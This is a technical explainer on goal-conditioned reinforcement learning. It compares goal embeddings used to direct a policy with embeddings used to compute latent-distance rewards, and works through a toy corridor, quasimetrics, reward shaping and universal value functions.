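# Using one goal embedding both to direct a policy and to compute its reward in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

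## Background: the jobs a goal does inside a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent for many tasks, instead of the usual one, by giving it a goal as an extra input. The goal might be a position to drive to, or a photograph of how a table should look after a robot arm has rearranged it. The agent earns reward for reaching its current goal.

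A goal given as a photograph is an awkward input, so many systems use a neural network to turn it into a fairly short list of numbers, called a vector. The agent takes this vector as its instruction. In many of these systems, the training code also uses the vector to compute the reward, by measuring its distance from the vector for the current situation. A vector that works well for one of these uses can fail for the other.

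### A corridor with nine cells

The difference is easier to see in a toy world where nine cells form a U-shaped corridor on a grid. From one end to the other, the cells are (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (0,3), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (2,1) and (2,0). A wall fills the gap between the two arms. At each time step the agent can try to move one cell in any of the four grid directions, but it stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall. The agent starts at (0,0), and its goal is (2,0).

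| Cell | (0,0) | (0,1) | (0,2) | (0,3) | (1,3) | (2,3) | (2,2) | (2,1) | (2,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps left to the goal | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Straight-line distance to the goal | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.83 | 3.61 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The goal is 2 units from the start in a straight line through the wall, but walking there takes 8 steps. If the agent walks the right way, its straight-line distance to the goal grows for the first three steps and is back to 2 units only after six.

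### States, rewards and values

The *state* $s$ is the agent's situation at one time step, here the cell it stands in. The *action* $a$ is what it does there. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that picks the action, possibly with some randomness. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step that ends outside the goal and 0 for the step that reaches it, at which point the episode is over. Training does not aim at the next reward alone but at the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on:

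$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Rewards alone give this agent very little information about its progress. The first seven steps of a perfect walk each earn −1, and so does bumping into the wall. A *value function* $V(s)$ provides that information by estimating the return from each state under a given policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the best possible policy, the value is about −5.22 in the first cell and −4.69 in the second. The increase shows that moving from the first cell to the second is progress, even though the step earns −1.

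Most of the methods relevant here learn the action-value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ a small step towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Good estimates form next to the goal first, then spread backwards along the corridor one cell at a time.

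That update needs only a single transition, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It doesn't matter why the agent took the action, so the training code can keep old transitions in a *replay buffer* and reuse them long after the policy has changed. Learning about one policy from data that another policy gathered is called *off-policy* learning. Offline methods are the extreme case, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts during training. The data still has to contain the useful moves. If no stored walk turns the corner at (0,3), an agent that learns from a table of values has no evidence about what lies beyond that corner.

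### Four places where the goal enters

Now let the goal $g$ vary from one episode to the next. It turns up in four places.

- It is an input to the policy, which becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. At (0,2) the right move depends on whether the goal is (2,0) or (0,0).
- It is an input to the value function, $V(s,g)$ or $Q(s,a,g)$, since the same cell can be close to one goal and far from another. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, gave the single network that covers all such pairs its name.
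- It is an argument of the reward, $r(s', g)$, because some piece of code has to compare where the agent ended up with where it was meant to go.
- It is a label in the replay buffer, stored beside each transition, and it fixes which goal that transition will later train the agent to reach.

A diagram in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the first and third jobs. In it, the policy picks an action based on the agent's goal, and the agent computes its reward internally by comparing its state with that goal.

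In an agent with a separate policy network, the goal is used after training only as an input to the policy. Deleting the reward code and replay buffer at that point would not change the agent's behavior. A bad reward still affects the final agent because it shapes the policy during training. A bad policy input limits both what the policy can learn and what people can ask it to do afterwards.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) builds the split into its definition of a goal as a pair $(z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact code for the goal and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. In this account, $R_g$ determines what counts as achieving the goal, the policy determines how the agent gets there, and both can use $z_g$. Farama's *Multi-goal API* for simulated robots makes a similar split.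 Each environment reports the goal the agent should achieve and the one it has currently achieved as separate entries, and exposes the reward as a function of the two that users can call again with a different goal.

### Where a learned encoder can stand

A *goal embedding* is the vector $z_g = e(g)$ that a learned encoder $e$ produces from a goal $g$. The encoder can be trained in almost any way. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) uses the encoder from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images into short vectors and rebuild the images from them. That training does not use actions or the number of steps between one scene and another.

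Such a vector can replace the raw goal in any of the four jobs, and designs differ. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) train a robot arm using plain target positions for all four jobs. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) feed an embedding to the policy, and to the value function where the algorithm has one, but compute the reward by checking whether the state equals the goal. Nair and colleagues use one encoder for all four jobs.

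| | Policy input | Value input | Reward | Stored label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | position | position | position within a tolerance | position |
| Park and colleagues | embedding | embedding | exact match of states | state |
| Nair and colleagues | embedding | embedding | distance between embeddings | embedding |

*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2025) uses the opposite of Park's arrangement. It gives the network that chooses actions the goal itself, and uses a learned similarity function only to judge whether an attempt ended near that goal. This judgement serves as a target for supervised training rather than as a reward, but it does the same kind of scoring. An agent therefore doesn't have to use the same goal vector for every job. Separating the jobs also allows controlled experiments. *Do Better Goal Representations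 Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury et al., 2026) changes the goal code that the networks receive and leaves the reward at 0 for reaching the goal and −1 otherwise.

The stored goal label also raises a small problem. The algorithm of Nair and colleagues stores states in raw form and re-encodes them at every update, but it stores goals as vectors and keeps fine-tuning the encoder during training. An old goal vector may therefore come from a slightly different version of the encoder than the state vectors used alongside it.

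### Distances, tests and labels

A *latent-distance reward* is minus the distance between the embedding of the state the agent has reached and the goal embedding:

$$r(s', g) = -\lVert e(s') - e(g) \rVert$$

Using the distance between embeddings is one of two common ways to get a reward when nobody has written one by hand. *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the other, which is to learn the reward function directly. Embedding distance is attractive for image goals because two photographs of nearly the same scene can differ in many pixels, and a distance between good embeddings might ignore those differences. It also gives a graded reward at every step, whereas a constant −1 doesn't show the agent which way to move. In the corridor, an encoder that returned each cell's coordinates would give the negative of the straight-line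 distances in the table above. A learned distance can also help without becoming the reward. *ChronoSRL* (2026) uses one only to shape the internal representation of its critic, the network that estimates values.

*Temporal distance*, $d^*(s,g)$, is the smallest number of steps in which an agent can get from $s$ to $g$. It is 8 from the first corridor cell to the last. Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, treat it as the length of the shortest path on a graph whose arrows are single moves. When moves have random outcomes, their version is a lower bound on the number of steps an agent will need. A learning agent isn't given this distance, and recorded experience only bounds it from above. For example, a walk that took 20 steps between two states shows that the distance is at most 20, but it could be 8.

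Temporal distance can also depend on direction. If a one-way door is placed at (1,3), the goal is still 8 steps from the start, but the start is now unreachable from the goal. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that an ordinary distance between two vectors cannot match temporal distance exactly in such a world, because it is the same in both directions. Temporal distance also determines the best achievable value in a deterministic world if the agent receives a single reward of 1 at the time step when it stands in the goal, and 0 before that. This value is $V^*(s,g) = \gamma^{d^*(s,g)}$, which Park and colleagues use to recover temporal distances from learned values. For the corridor's first cell with $\gamma = 0.9$, it is $0.9^8$, or about 0.43.

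A *success test* checks, without using the learned embedding, whether the agent reached the goal. In the corridor, the agent succeeds if it stands in (2,0). For a robot pushing a box, Andrychowicz and colleagues check whether the box is within a fixed tolerance of the target position. *OGBench* (2024), a widely used set of benchmark tasks, defines a success criterion for each task and scores an agent by its average success rate over five preset goals. An independent test matters most when the reward is a latent distance. If the encoder gives two different scenes nearly the same vector, the agent can collect almost the highest possible reward in the wrong scene, and a graph of its reward won't show the failure.

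*Relabelling* means replacing the goal stored with a past experience by another goal and recomputing the reward. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, explain that the recorded transitions remain valid under any goal, because the goal influences which actions the agent picks but not how the world responds to them. Relabelling requires training code that can compute the reward for the new goal. The learning method must also work off-policy, because an agent with the new goal would generally have acted differently.

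Suppose the agent's goal is (2,0), but it walks three steps to (0,3) and runs out of time. With the original goal, its rewards are −1, −1 and −1. Relabeling the walk with (0,3) as the goal changes them to −1, −1 and 0, so the buffer now holds an example of reaching a goal. Choosing the new goal from outcomes in the same episode is called hindsight experience replay. New goals can also come from elsewhere, and Nair and colleagues draw half of theirs from the distribution of vectors that their encoder produces.

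With a latent-distance reward, relabeling changes the numbers more. If the encoder returns coordinates, the three steps earn −2.24, −2.83 and −3.61 under the original label, because each step moves farther from the goal. Under the new label, they earn −2, −1 and 0. Relabeling changes both the goal input to the networks and the reward. Since both come from the same encoder, any fault in it enters the training data twice.

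To direct a policy, the embedding has to distinguish goals that call for different actions. To compute a reward, it has to rank outcomes so that the agent does best by reaching the goal. A vector that meets one of these demands may not meet the other. The relabelled walk raises a separate difficulty. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the goal the agent started with, the outcome it produced, and the goal that relabelling puts in the record, and they object that failed attempts are "silently reinterpreted" as successes. The walk to (0,3) is good evidence about how to reach (0,3), but the new label no longer records that the agent was trying to reach (2,0). This leaves open what a training method assumes about the agent's behaviour when it stores an outcome the agent merely reached as the goal it was pursuing.

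## The mathematics: what a policy input must preserve and what a reward must preserve

A policy needs the goal vector only to identify the goal, whereas a latent-distance reward depends on how far that vector is from others. Assigning each goal a new, distinct vector therefore preserves what the policy needs, but it can ruin the reward by changing those distances.

### Renaming the goals

Suppose the encoder $e$ gives every goal a different vector, so that the vector determines the goal. Take any policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ that works with raw goals. A policy that receives vectors can copy it by decoding first:

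$$\pi'(a \mid s, z) = \pi(a \mid s, e^{-1}(z))$$

Conversely, a policy on vectors becomes a policy on raw goals if it encodes the goal before acting. The two kinds of policy can therefore produce the same behaviors, including the same best ones. The same substitution works for the value functions $V(s,g)$ and $Q(s,a,g)$. This argument does not depend on where the vectors lie, so it holds for an encrypted version of the goal as well as for its coordinates.

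A policy input can preserve even less. Two goals can share a vector if every state has some action that is optimal for both. In the corridor, this is true of any two neighboring cells, provided the episode ends as soon as the agent reaches its goal. For example, the goals (2,1) and (2,0) have the same optimal move in each of the first seven cells. An agent whose goal is (2,1) has finished when it gets there, so the action at (2,1) only has to be optimal for (2,0), and it can be a step forward. For the same reason, the action at (2,0) can be a step back. Five vectors are therefore enough to direct an agent to all nine cells. Cells two apart can't share a vector, because the optimal moves toward them from the cell in between are opposite.

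A code of this kind is a *sufficient goal representation*, meaning it keeps enough information for an optimal policy to act on. The value network needs more. The start is 7 steps from (2,1) and 8 from (2,0), so if the two goals share a vector, the network's estimate is wrong for at least one of them. The problem is worse for a reward based on embedding distance, which would be zero in both cells. An agent sent to (2,0) could then stop one cell short without losing any reward.

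Merging can also be approximate. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a distance between state-goal pairs and proves that the values of two pairs under a given policy differ by at most this distance. Merging two pairs therefore adds no error to the value estimate if their distance is zero, and little if it is small.

### The same renaming under a distance reward

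If one encoder handles both states and goals and is one-to-one, the latent distance is zero only at the goal. Being one-to-one does not constrain how that distance ranks the other cells. For a fixed goal, we can list the other cells in any order and assign them the codes 1, 2, 3 and so on, with 0 for the goal. This code is one-to-one, and its distances rank the cells in the order we chose.

Suppose each corridor cell's code is its number of steps to the goal, (2,0), except that the codes of the start and (2,1) are swapped. The start's code is then 1 away from the goal's, and the code of (2,1) is 8 away. A policy can use these codes as well as any others. But under the distance reward, the perfect walk receives a total penalty of 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 8 = 35, while standing still receives a penalty of 1 per step. Walking to the goal is therefore better than never moving only if the episode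 lasts at least 36 steps.

A distance reward needs three properties that a policy input does not need. It must be zero at success and nowhere else, it must rank states by their progress towards the goal, and its scale must be meaningful when the agent adds up distances over many steps.

### Three codes for one corridor

Three more natural codes for the nine cells show how much depends on this. The first is the cell's coordinates. The second is a *one-hot* code, a list of nine numbers with a 1 in the cell's place and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these lists differ in exactly two places, so the distance between them is always $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The third is the cell's position along the path, from 0 to 8.

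| Code | Distance to the goal after each step of the perfect walk | Cost of walking to the goal | Cost of standing still for 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 2.24, 2.83, 3.61, 3.16, 3.00, 2.00, 1.00, 0 | 17.83 | 16.00 |
| One-hot | 1.41 seven times, then 0 | 9.90 | 11.31 |
| Path position | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 28 | 64 |

All three identify the goal equally well. With coordinates, however, the first correct step raises the distance from 2 to 2.24, and in an 8-step episode the agent earns more by standing still. In a 9-step episode, standing still gives a total penalty of 18, and walking gives slightly less. The discount has a similar effect. If the episode never times out and $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted penalty is 20 for standing still and 13.69 for walking, but at $\gamma = 0.8$ the penalties are 10 and 10.57. This setting, which people usually choose to keep training stable,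 thus determines whether the agent should go to its goal. Even when walking earns more, an agent exploring near the start only sees its reward fall as it moves the right way.

The one-hot reward is the ordinary −1 reward multiplied by 1.41. It has the right optimum from 8 steps on but gives no guidance before the last step. With path position as the embedding, the reward depends on the number of steps left, so every correct move raises it.

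Coordinate distance has the merit of never exceeding temporal distance. *METRA* (2023), which presents a method for learning skills without a given task, proves that an embedding distance has this property if and only if it is at most 1 for every single move. The condition is necessary because states one move apart have a temporal distance of at most 1. It is sufficient because, by the triangle inequality, the embedding distance between two states is at most the sum of the distances covered by each move on a shortest path between them. Coordinates meet this condition, but they underestimate the temporal distance to the far arm of the corridor. Pulling the two ends of the U apart while keeping each link at length 1 would straighten it and produce the path-position code.

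Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar criticism of embeddings learned by reconstructing images, including the one used by Nair and colleagues. They point out that this training doesn't capture how the environment moves from state to state. Even without walls, distance on a map can be a poor guide to travel time. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, give the example of a simple vehicle that can turn and drive along its heading but can't slide sideways. Turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing, each for a time $t$, moves it sideways by $t^2$. With $t = 0.1$, a sideways shift of 0.01 takes 0.4 units of time, whereas driving the same distance straight ahead takes 0.01. Two positions equally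 far from the goal on the map can therefore differ forty-fold in the time these maneuvers take.

### Order and scale

Reichlin, Vasco and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning from Sub-Optimal Data on Metric Spaces*, have a formal version of "an order that fits progress". They call an embedding $\phi$ *distance monotonic* if, for all states $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$,

$$d_S(s_1, s_3) < d_S(s_2, s_3) \implies \lVert \phi(s_1) - \phi(s_3) \rVert < \lVert \phi(s_2) - \phi(s_3) \rVert$$

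where $d_S$ is the temporal distance. Whenever $s_1$ is fewer steps from $s_3$ than $s_2$ is, its embedding must also be nearer. They prove that in a deterministic world with this property, an agent that always moves to the adjacent state with the smallest latent distance takes a shortest path. Suppose it didn't. Then some other adjacent state would be fewer steps from the goal, so its latent distance would be smaller too, and the agent would have picked that state instead.

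This theorem uses the distance as a value, to compare possible next states. A latent-distance reward instead adds up the distance over the whole episode, but in a deterministic world the same property is enough to make shortest paths optimal. If the goal is $D$ steps away at the start, the agent can't be closer than $D - t$ steps after $t$ moves, and on a shortest path it is always exactly that close. An agent that leaves the shortest paths therefore receives less reward than it could have at every later step until it arrives. This holds for any discount and any episode length. The property isn't necessary, since the one-hot code lacks it and shortest paths are still optimal in a long enough episode.

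Straight-line distance between embeddings often can't match temporal distance exactly, which is a reason to require only that it preserve the order. Suppose a junction leads to three dead ends, each one step away. Any two dead ends are 2 steps apart, so an exact embedding would have to place the junction at the midpoint between each pair. The second and third dead ends would then both lie directly opposite the first, at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Adding dimensions doesn't help. Spacing the dead ends evenly on a circle of radius 1 around the junction does preserve the order, with distances of 1 and 1.73 in place of 1 and 2.

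Scale starts to matter when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one action leaves the agent 5 steps from the goal, and another leaves it 1 or 8 steps away with equal chance. The second action is faster on average, with 4.5 steps left, so a reward of −1 per step favors it. But if the reward at each step is the negative of the remaining distance, the first action leads to a total of −(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = −15, while the second leads to −1 or −36, an average of −18.5. The distance-based reward therefore trains a more cautious agent than −1 per step does, even when distances in the embedding exactly equal the number of steps.

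The reward's zero point also matters if the episode ends at the goal. To avoid negative rewards, a designer might use 10 minus the number of steps left. An agent waiting at (2,1) would then receive 9 for every step it waits, but only a single 10 for finishing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that, in rewards generated by language models, bonuses given at every step can make longer episodes or a delayed finish yield more reward.

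The scale of a learned distance can also drift as the policy changes. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 and end the episode once a learned distance falls below a threshold. Their distance is based on half the average number of steps the agent takes, under its own behavior, to go from one state to the other and back. In the corridor, this is exactly 18 times the true number of steps for an agent that picks among the four directions at random. Once the agent walks straight, the factor is 1. With a threshold of 20, the agent would at first be rewarded only at the goal and the cell beside it, but later anywhere in the corridor. They call this problem the expanding ε-sphere. One remedy they offer is to measure the distance on random steps taken at the end of each episode, because a random policy doesn't change during training.

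### One-way doors

All the distances so far are the same in both directions, but in many environments they differ. Suppose eight rooms, numbered 0 to 7, form a ring. Two-way doors connect neighboring rooms, except that the door between 7 and 0 opens only from room 7. Getting from 7 to 0 takes 1 step, but getting back takes 7.

As with the one-way door in the corridor, no symmetric distance can match both numbers. Here, no symmetric distance can even rank the rooms correctly for every goal. Suppose for contradiction that some symmetric distance $D$ does.

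- On the way to room 7, room 0 is farther off than room 2 (7 steps against 5), so $D(0,7) > D(2,7)$.
- On the way to room 2, room 7 is farther off than room 0 (3 steps against 2), so $D(2,7) > D(0,2)$.
- On the way to room 0, room 2 is farther off than room 7 (2 steps against 1), so $D(0,2) > D(0,7)$.

Together these make $D(0,7)$ larger than itself. Whatever the encoder does, the order is wrong for at least one goal.

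Steccanella and Jonsson (2022), in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, knowingly accept this limit so that they can use ordinary norms, which are symmetric. They fit the distance to the shorter of the two directions, so rooms 7 and 0 would be 1 apart. An agent in room 0 with room 7 as its goal would then receive a penalty of 1 per step for standing still and 15 in total for the seven-step walk. Walking would give the smaller total penalty only in episodes of at least 16 steps. Reichlin and colleagues exclude such environments by assuming that the agent can undo every move.

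The alternative is a *quasimetric*, a function $d$ with non-negative values that satisfies

$$d(x,x) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$$

and need not be symmetric. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, prove that the optimal costs of reaching goals are exactly the quasimetrics. The triangle inequality holds because the best route from $x$ to $z$ is at least as good as the best route that passes through $y$. In the other direction, every quasimetric on a set of states is the table of optimal costs for some world. Optimality is essential here. An agent may be good at getting from A to B and from B to C and still blunder when someone sends it from A to C, and then its own costs violate the inequality.

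Ordinary vectors are still enough to build a quasimetric, if the function that compares them is asymmetric. *Metric Residual Networks*, an architecture that *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses, splits each vector into parts, and for each part adds the largest positive difference between two entries to the usual straight-line length. The paper that introduced it, *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proves that such functions can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a compact set (for vectors, a set that is closed and bounded). The key is an identity:

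$$d(x,y) = \max_z \big( d(x,z) - d(y,z) \big)_+$$

where the plus sign turns negative numbers into 0. By the triangle inequality no $z$ can push the difference above $d(x,y)$, and $z = y$ reaches it. So if each state's vector lists its distances to all the other states, the largest positive difference between two lists recovers the distance, direction included. In the ring, comparing the lists of rooms 7 and 0 returns 1 in one direction and 7 in the other.

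A quasimetric form doesn't guarantee that the learned distances are correct. Yamada and colleagues point out that the form alone carries no information about which moves are physically possible or which paths are blocked, so a learner has to get that from local constraints. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), methods that fit quasimetrics over several steps can be sensitive to a quasimetric assumption that doesn't match the task.

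### Dual goal representations

A list of distances is also the idea behind the dual goal representations of Park and colleagues, who use it as an input for the policy. Their ideal code for a goal is the function that returns the temporal distance to that goal from every state:

$$\varphi^\vee(g) = \big( s \mapsto d^*(s,g) \big)$$

For the corridor goal (2,0) this is the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. They prove two theorems about it.

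The first is sufficiency, which means that some policy that sees only the current state and this code performs as well as the best policy that sees the goal itself. The proof constructs a policy that, given a state $s$ and a code $f$, takes the action that maximizes the expected value of $\gamma^{f(s')}$ over the next state $s'$. For $f = \varphi^\vee(g)$, that quantity is the expected optimal value of the next state, because $\gamma^{d^*(s',g)} = V^*(s',g)$. The policy therefore always picks an action with the highest $Q^*(s,a,g)$, which makes it optimal. This step also holds when outcomes are random, because $d^*$ is then defined as $\log_\gamma V^*$.

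The second theorem is noise invariance. Suppose each observation, such as a photograph, comes from one underlying state plus irrelevant detail, and that no two underlying states can produce the same observation. Suppose also that the reward depends only on the underlying states. Two photographs of the same scene in different light, used as goals, then give the same reward at every step under every policy. They therefore have the same optimal values, which give them the same temporal distances and hence the same code. This result depends heavily on the assumption about the reward, because if lighting counted towards success, the two photographs would be different goals and have different codes.

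The dual code separates (2,1) from (2,0) in the corridor, a distinction a policy doesn't need, so it isn't the smallest sufficient code. The extra information also makes it suitable for computing the reward, if one uses the entry for the current state. That entry is $d^*(s,g)$, and its negative is the step-counting reward.

Looking up an entry is different from measuring the distance between two goal vectors, and the difference becomes serious in the practical version. A network can't output a whole function, so Park and colleagues train two encoders, $\psi$ for states and $\varphi$ for goals, and fit the inner product $\psi(s)^\top \varphi(g)$ to a transformed temporal distance. The policy then receives $\varphi(g)$. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $\varphi$ by $M\varphi$ and $\psi$ by $(M^{-1})^\top \psi$ leaves every inner product unchanged, so the fit is equally good, but the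 distances between goal vectors can change. For example, two states whose $\varphi$-vectors differ from the goal's by (1, 0) and (0, 2) are 1 and 2 away from it. If $M$ multiplies the first coordinate by ten and divides the second by ten, they are 10 and 0.2 away, so the second state is now the closer one.

The order in which a latent-distance reward built from $\varphi$ ranks the two states would thus depend on an accident of training that doesn't affect the fitted values. This is about the clearest case of a vector that is good for directing a policy but that there is no reason to expect to be good for computing its reward, and Park and colleagues don't use it for that.

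### Inner products and norms

An inner product is a justified choice because, in a world with finitely many states, it can reproduce any table of numbers, including the one for the ring with its one-way door. Let $\psi(s)$ be the one-hot code of $s$ and let $\varphi(g)$ be the table's column for $g$. Their inner product is then the entry for $s$ and $g$.

For continuous states, *METRA* uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem to prove that the inner product of a vector computed from $s$ and a vector computed from $g$ can approximate any continuous function of $s$ and $g$ on a compact set as closely as desired, given long enough vectors. The theorem applies because each inner product is a sum of terms, each a function of $s$ multiplied by a function of $g$, and multiplying two such sums yields another sum of the same kind. These sums also include the constant functions, and for any two different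 pairs $(s, g)$, some sum takes different values on them.

A norm distance $\lVert \varphi(s) - \varphi(g) \rVert$ can't approximate every function of $s$ and $g$ arbitrarily closely, however many dimensions $\varphi$ has. It is symmetric, is zero whenever the two inputs coincide, and obeys the triangle inequality, so it can't approximate a function that breaks any of these rules by a fixed amount. Euclidean distance also can't match some functions that obey all three rules, as the junction with three dead ends shows.

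An inner product's generality is a drawback when it is used to compute the reward. If poorly trained, it may score a wrong state above the goal itself, or violate the triangle inequality by making the distance to a goal longer than the total distance through an intermediate state. A norm or a quasimetric rules out both errors by construction.

### Distances as potentials

There is one established way to add a distance to a reward without changing what the agent should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, which means giving the agent extra reward as guidance. They proved that the optimal policies stay the same if the extra reward is a discounted difference

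$$F(s,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the *potential* $\Phi$ is any function of the state. They also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, any other change can make the agent's best policy a bad one for the original task, unless one knows more about the world.

Guidance without this form has failed in practice. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught a simulated bicycle to balance and drive to a goal. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes what happened when they rewarded driving towards the goal but didn't punish driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, because part of each lap headed towards the goal and earned the reward again. Murphy gives a similar example of a soccer player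 that earns a bonus for touching the ball and so touches it repeatedly.

With a potential, the agent pays back on the way out whatever it earned on the way in. Adding up the discounted extra rewards over a whole episode, each $\Phi(s_t)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and what remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right vanishes if the episode goes on forever and $\Phi$ is bounded, or if the episode ends in a final state whose potential is 0. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which does not depend on the policy.

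Klassen goes through the proof in terms of action values. The optimal $Q^*$ satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[ R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \big]$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation, gives the same equation for $Q^* - \Phi$, with $R + F$ as the reward. Shaping therefore subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from every action value in state $s$, so the best action stays best. The same identity holds for every fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

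In the corridor, with a reward of −1 per step and 0 on arrival, no discount, and episodes of 8 steps, walking earns −7 and standing still earns −8. Adding minus the coordinate distance at every step lowers these totals to −24.83 for walking and −24 for standing still, so the extra reward changes the best policy. Using the same distance as a potential instead, with $\Phi(s) = -\lVert e(s) - e(g) \rVert$, gives −5 for walking and −8 for standing still. The potential term still subtracts 0.24 on the first correct step, but later steps make up for it.

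The conditions on how episodes end matter in practice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) states them as an infinite horizon or an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. If the corridor episodes are cut to 4 steps, the original reward is −4 whatever the agent does. With the potential, standing still earns −4 and walking earns −5.16, because the episode ends before the agent has recovered its loss. *EvIL* (2024) repairs the undiscounted case by adding $\Phi(s_{\text{first}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{last}})$ at the final step, which brings the total extra reward to zero.

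Shaping can fix a latent-distance reward only if there is another reward to shape. With no original reward, every $Q^*(s,a)$ is 0, so every shaped value is $-\Phi(s)$ and all policies tie. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the negative coordinate distance as the potential, an agent that stands at the start of the corridor forever earns 0.2 per step, for a discounted total of 2, the same as an agent that walks to the goal. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies of a task defined by some other reward, but when the latent distance is the only reward, the embedding defines the task.

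Steccanella and Jonsson use their learned distance both ways. Their planner's only reward is minus the distance to the goal, so a bad embedding can send it to the wrong place. In separate experiments, they add the discounted difference to the environment's reward. The theorem applies there, so an inaccurate distance can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. Murphy notes that for a learner with a table of values, shaping is equivalent to starting the table at $\Phi$ instead of at zero. The distance acts as a first guess that experience corrects. The ideal guess is $V^*$, with which every correct move earns 0 on average and every mistake earns less.

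### What a network can represent and what it learns

These arguments about policy inputs show that a good policy exists for a given code, but not that training will find it. The policy in the sufficiency proof compares the possible next states of every action, which requires knowing how actions affect the environment. A real policy network has to learn that from data. Similarly, the universality result for inner products allows vectors of any length, but real ones have a few hundred entries.

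Renaming goals one-to-one leaves every policy available, but it can make those policies harder or easier to learn. If the codes of a million goals are shuffled at random, a network trained on half of them has no basis for guessing what the other half mean, whereas with coordinates it could interpolate. Park and colleagues found that recoding goals one-to-one as temporal distances made a light-switching puzzle much easier to learn, although in principle it made no new policy possible.

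None of this affects a learner that keeps a separate table entry for every goal. If the reward stays fixed, it learns the same policy at the same speed under any one-to-one code. But if the code also sets the reward, even this learner may end up standing at the start of the corridor.

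## Universal value functions: embeddings learned from values

An agent with thousands of possible states and goals can't practice every state-goal pair, so its value network has to generalize from a small share of the pairs to the rest. Schaul and colleagues designed the universal value function approximator (UVFA) to do this. It learns goal embeddings from values, so two goals get similar vectors if the agent's prospects of reaching them are similar from every state, even if the goals look different.

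### Filling in a table of values

The simplest UVFA concatenates the state and the goal as input to a single network. The two-stream design uses one network to turn the state into a vector $x_s$ and another to turn the goal into a vector $z_g$, then combines them into a value with a simple function, usually the inner product.

Using two streams makes a faster training method possible. Schaul and colleagues put the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then find a vector for each row and each column so that the inner products of row and column vectors reproduce the entries as closely as possible. The length of these vectors is the *rank* of the factorization. Finally, they train one network to predict each row's vector from the state, and the other to predict each column's vector from the goal.

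Suppose a doorway joins two rooms. Three states lie 1, 2 and 3 steps before it, and three goals lie 1, 2 and 3 steps beyond it. With a reward of 1 on arrival and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of a state for a goal is 0.9 to the power of the number of steps between them. The value for one state-goal pair is missing because the agent has no experience with that pair.

| | Goal 1 step beyond | Goal 2 steps beyond | Goal 3 steps beyond |
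|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 step before | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| State 2 steps before | 0.73 | ? | 0.59 |
| State 3 steps before | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

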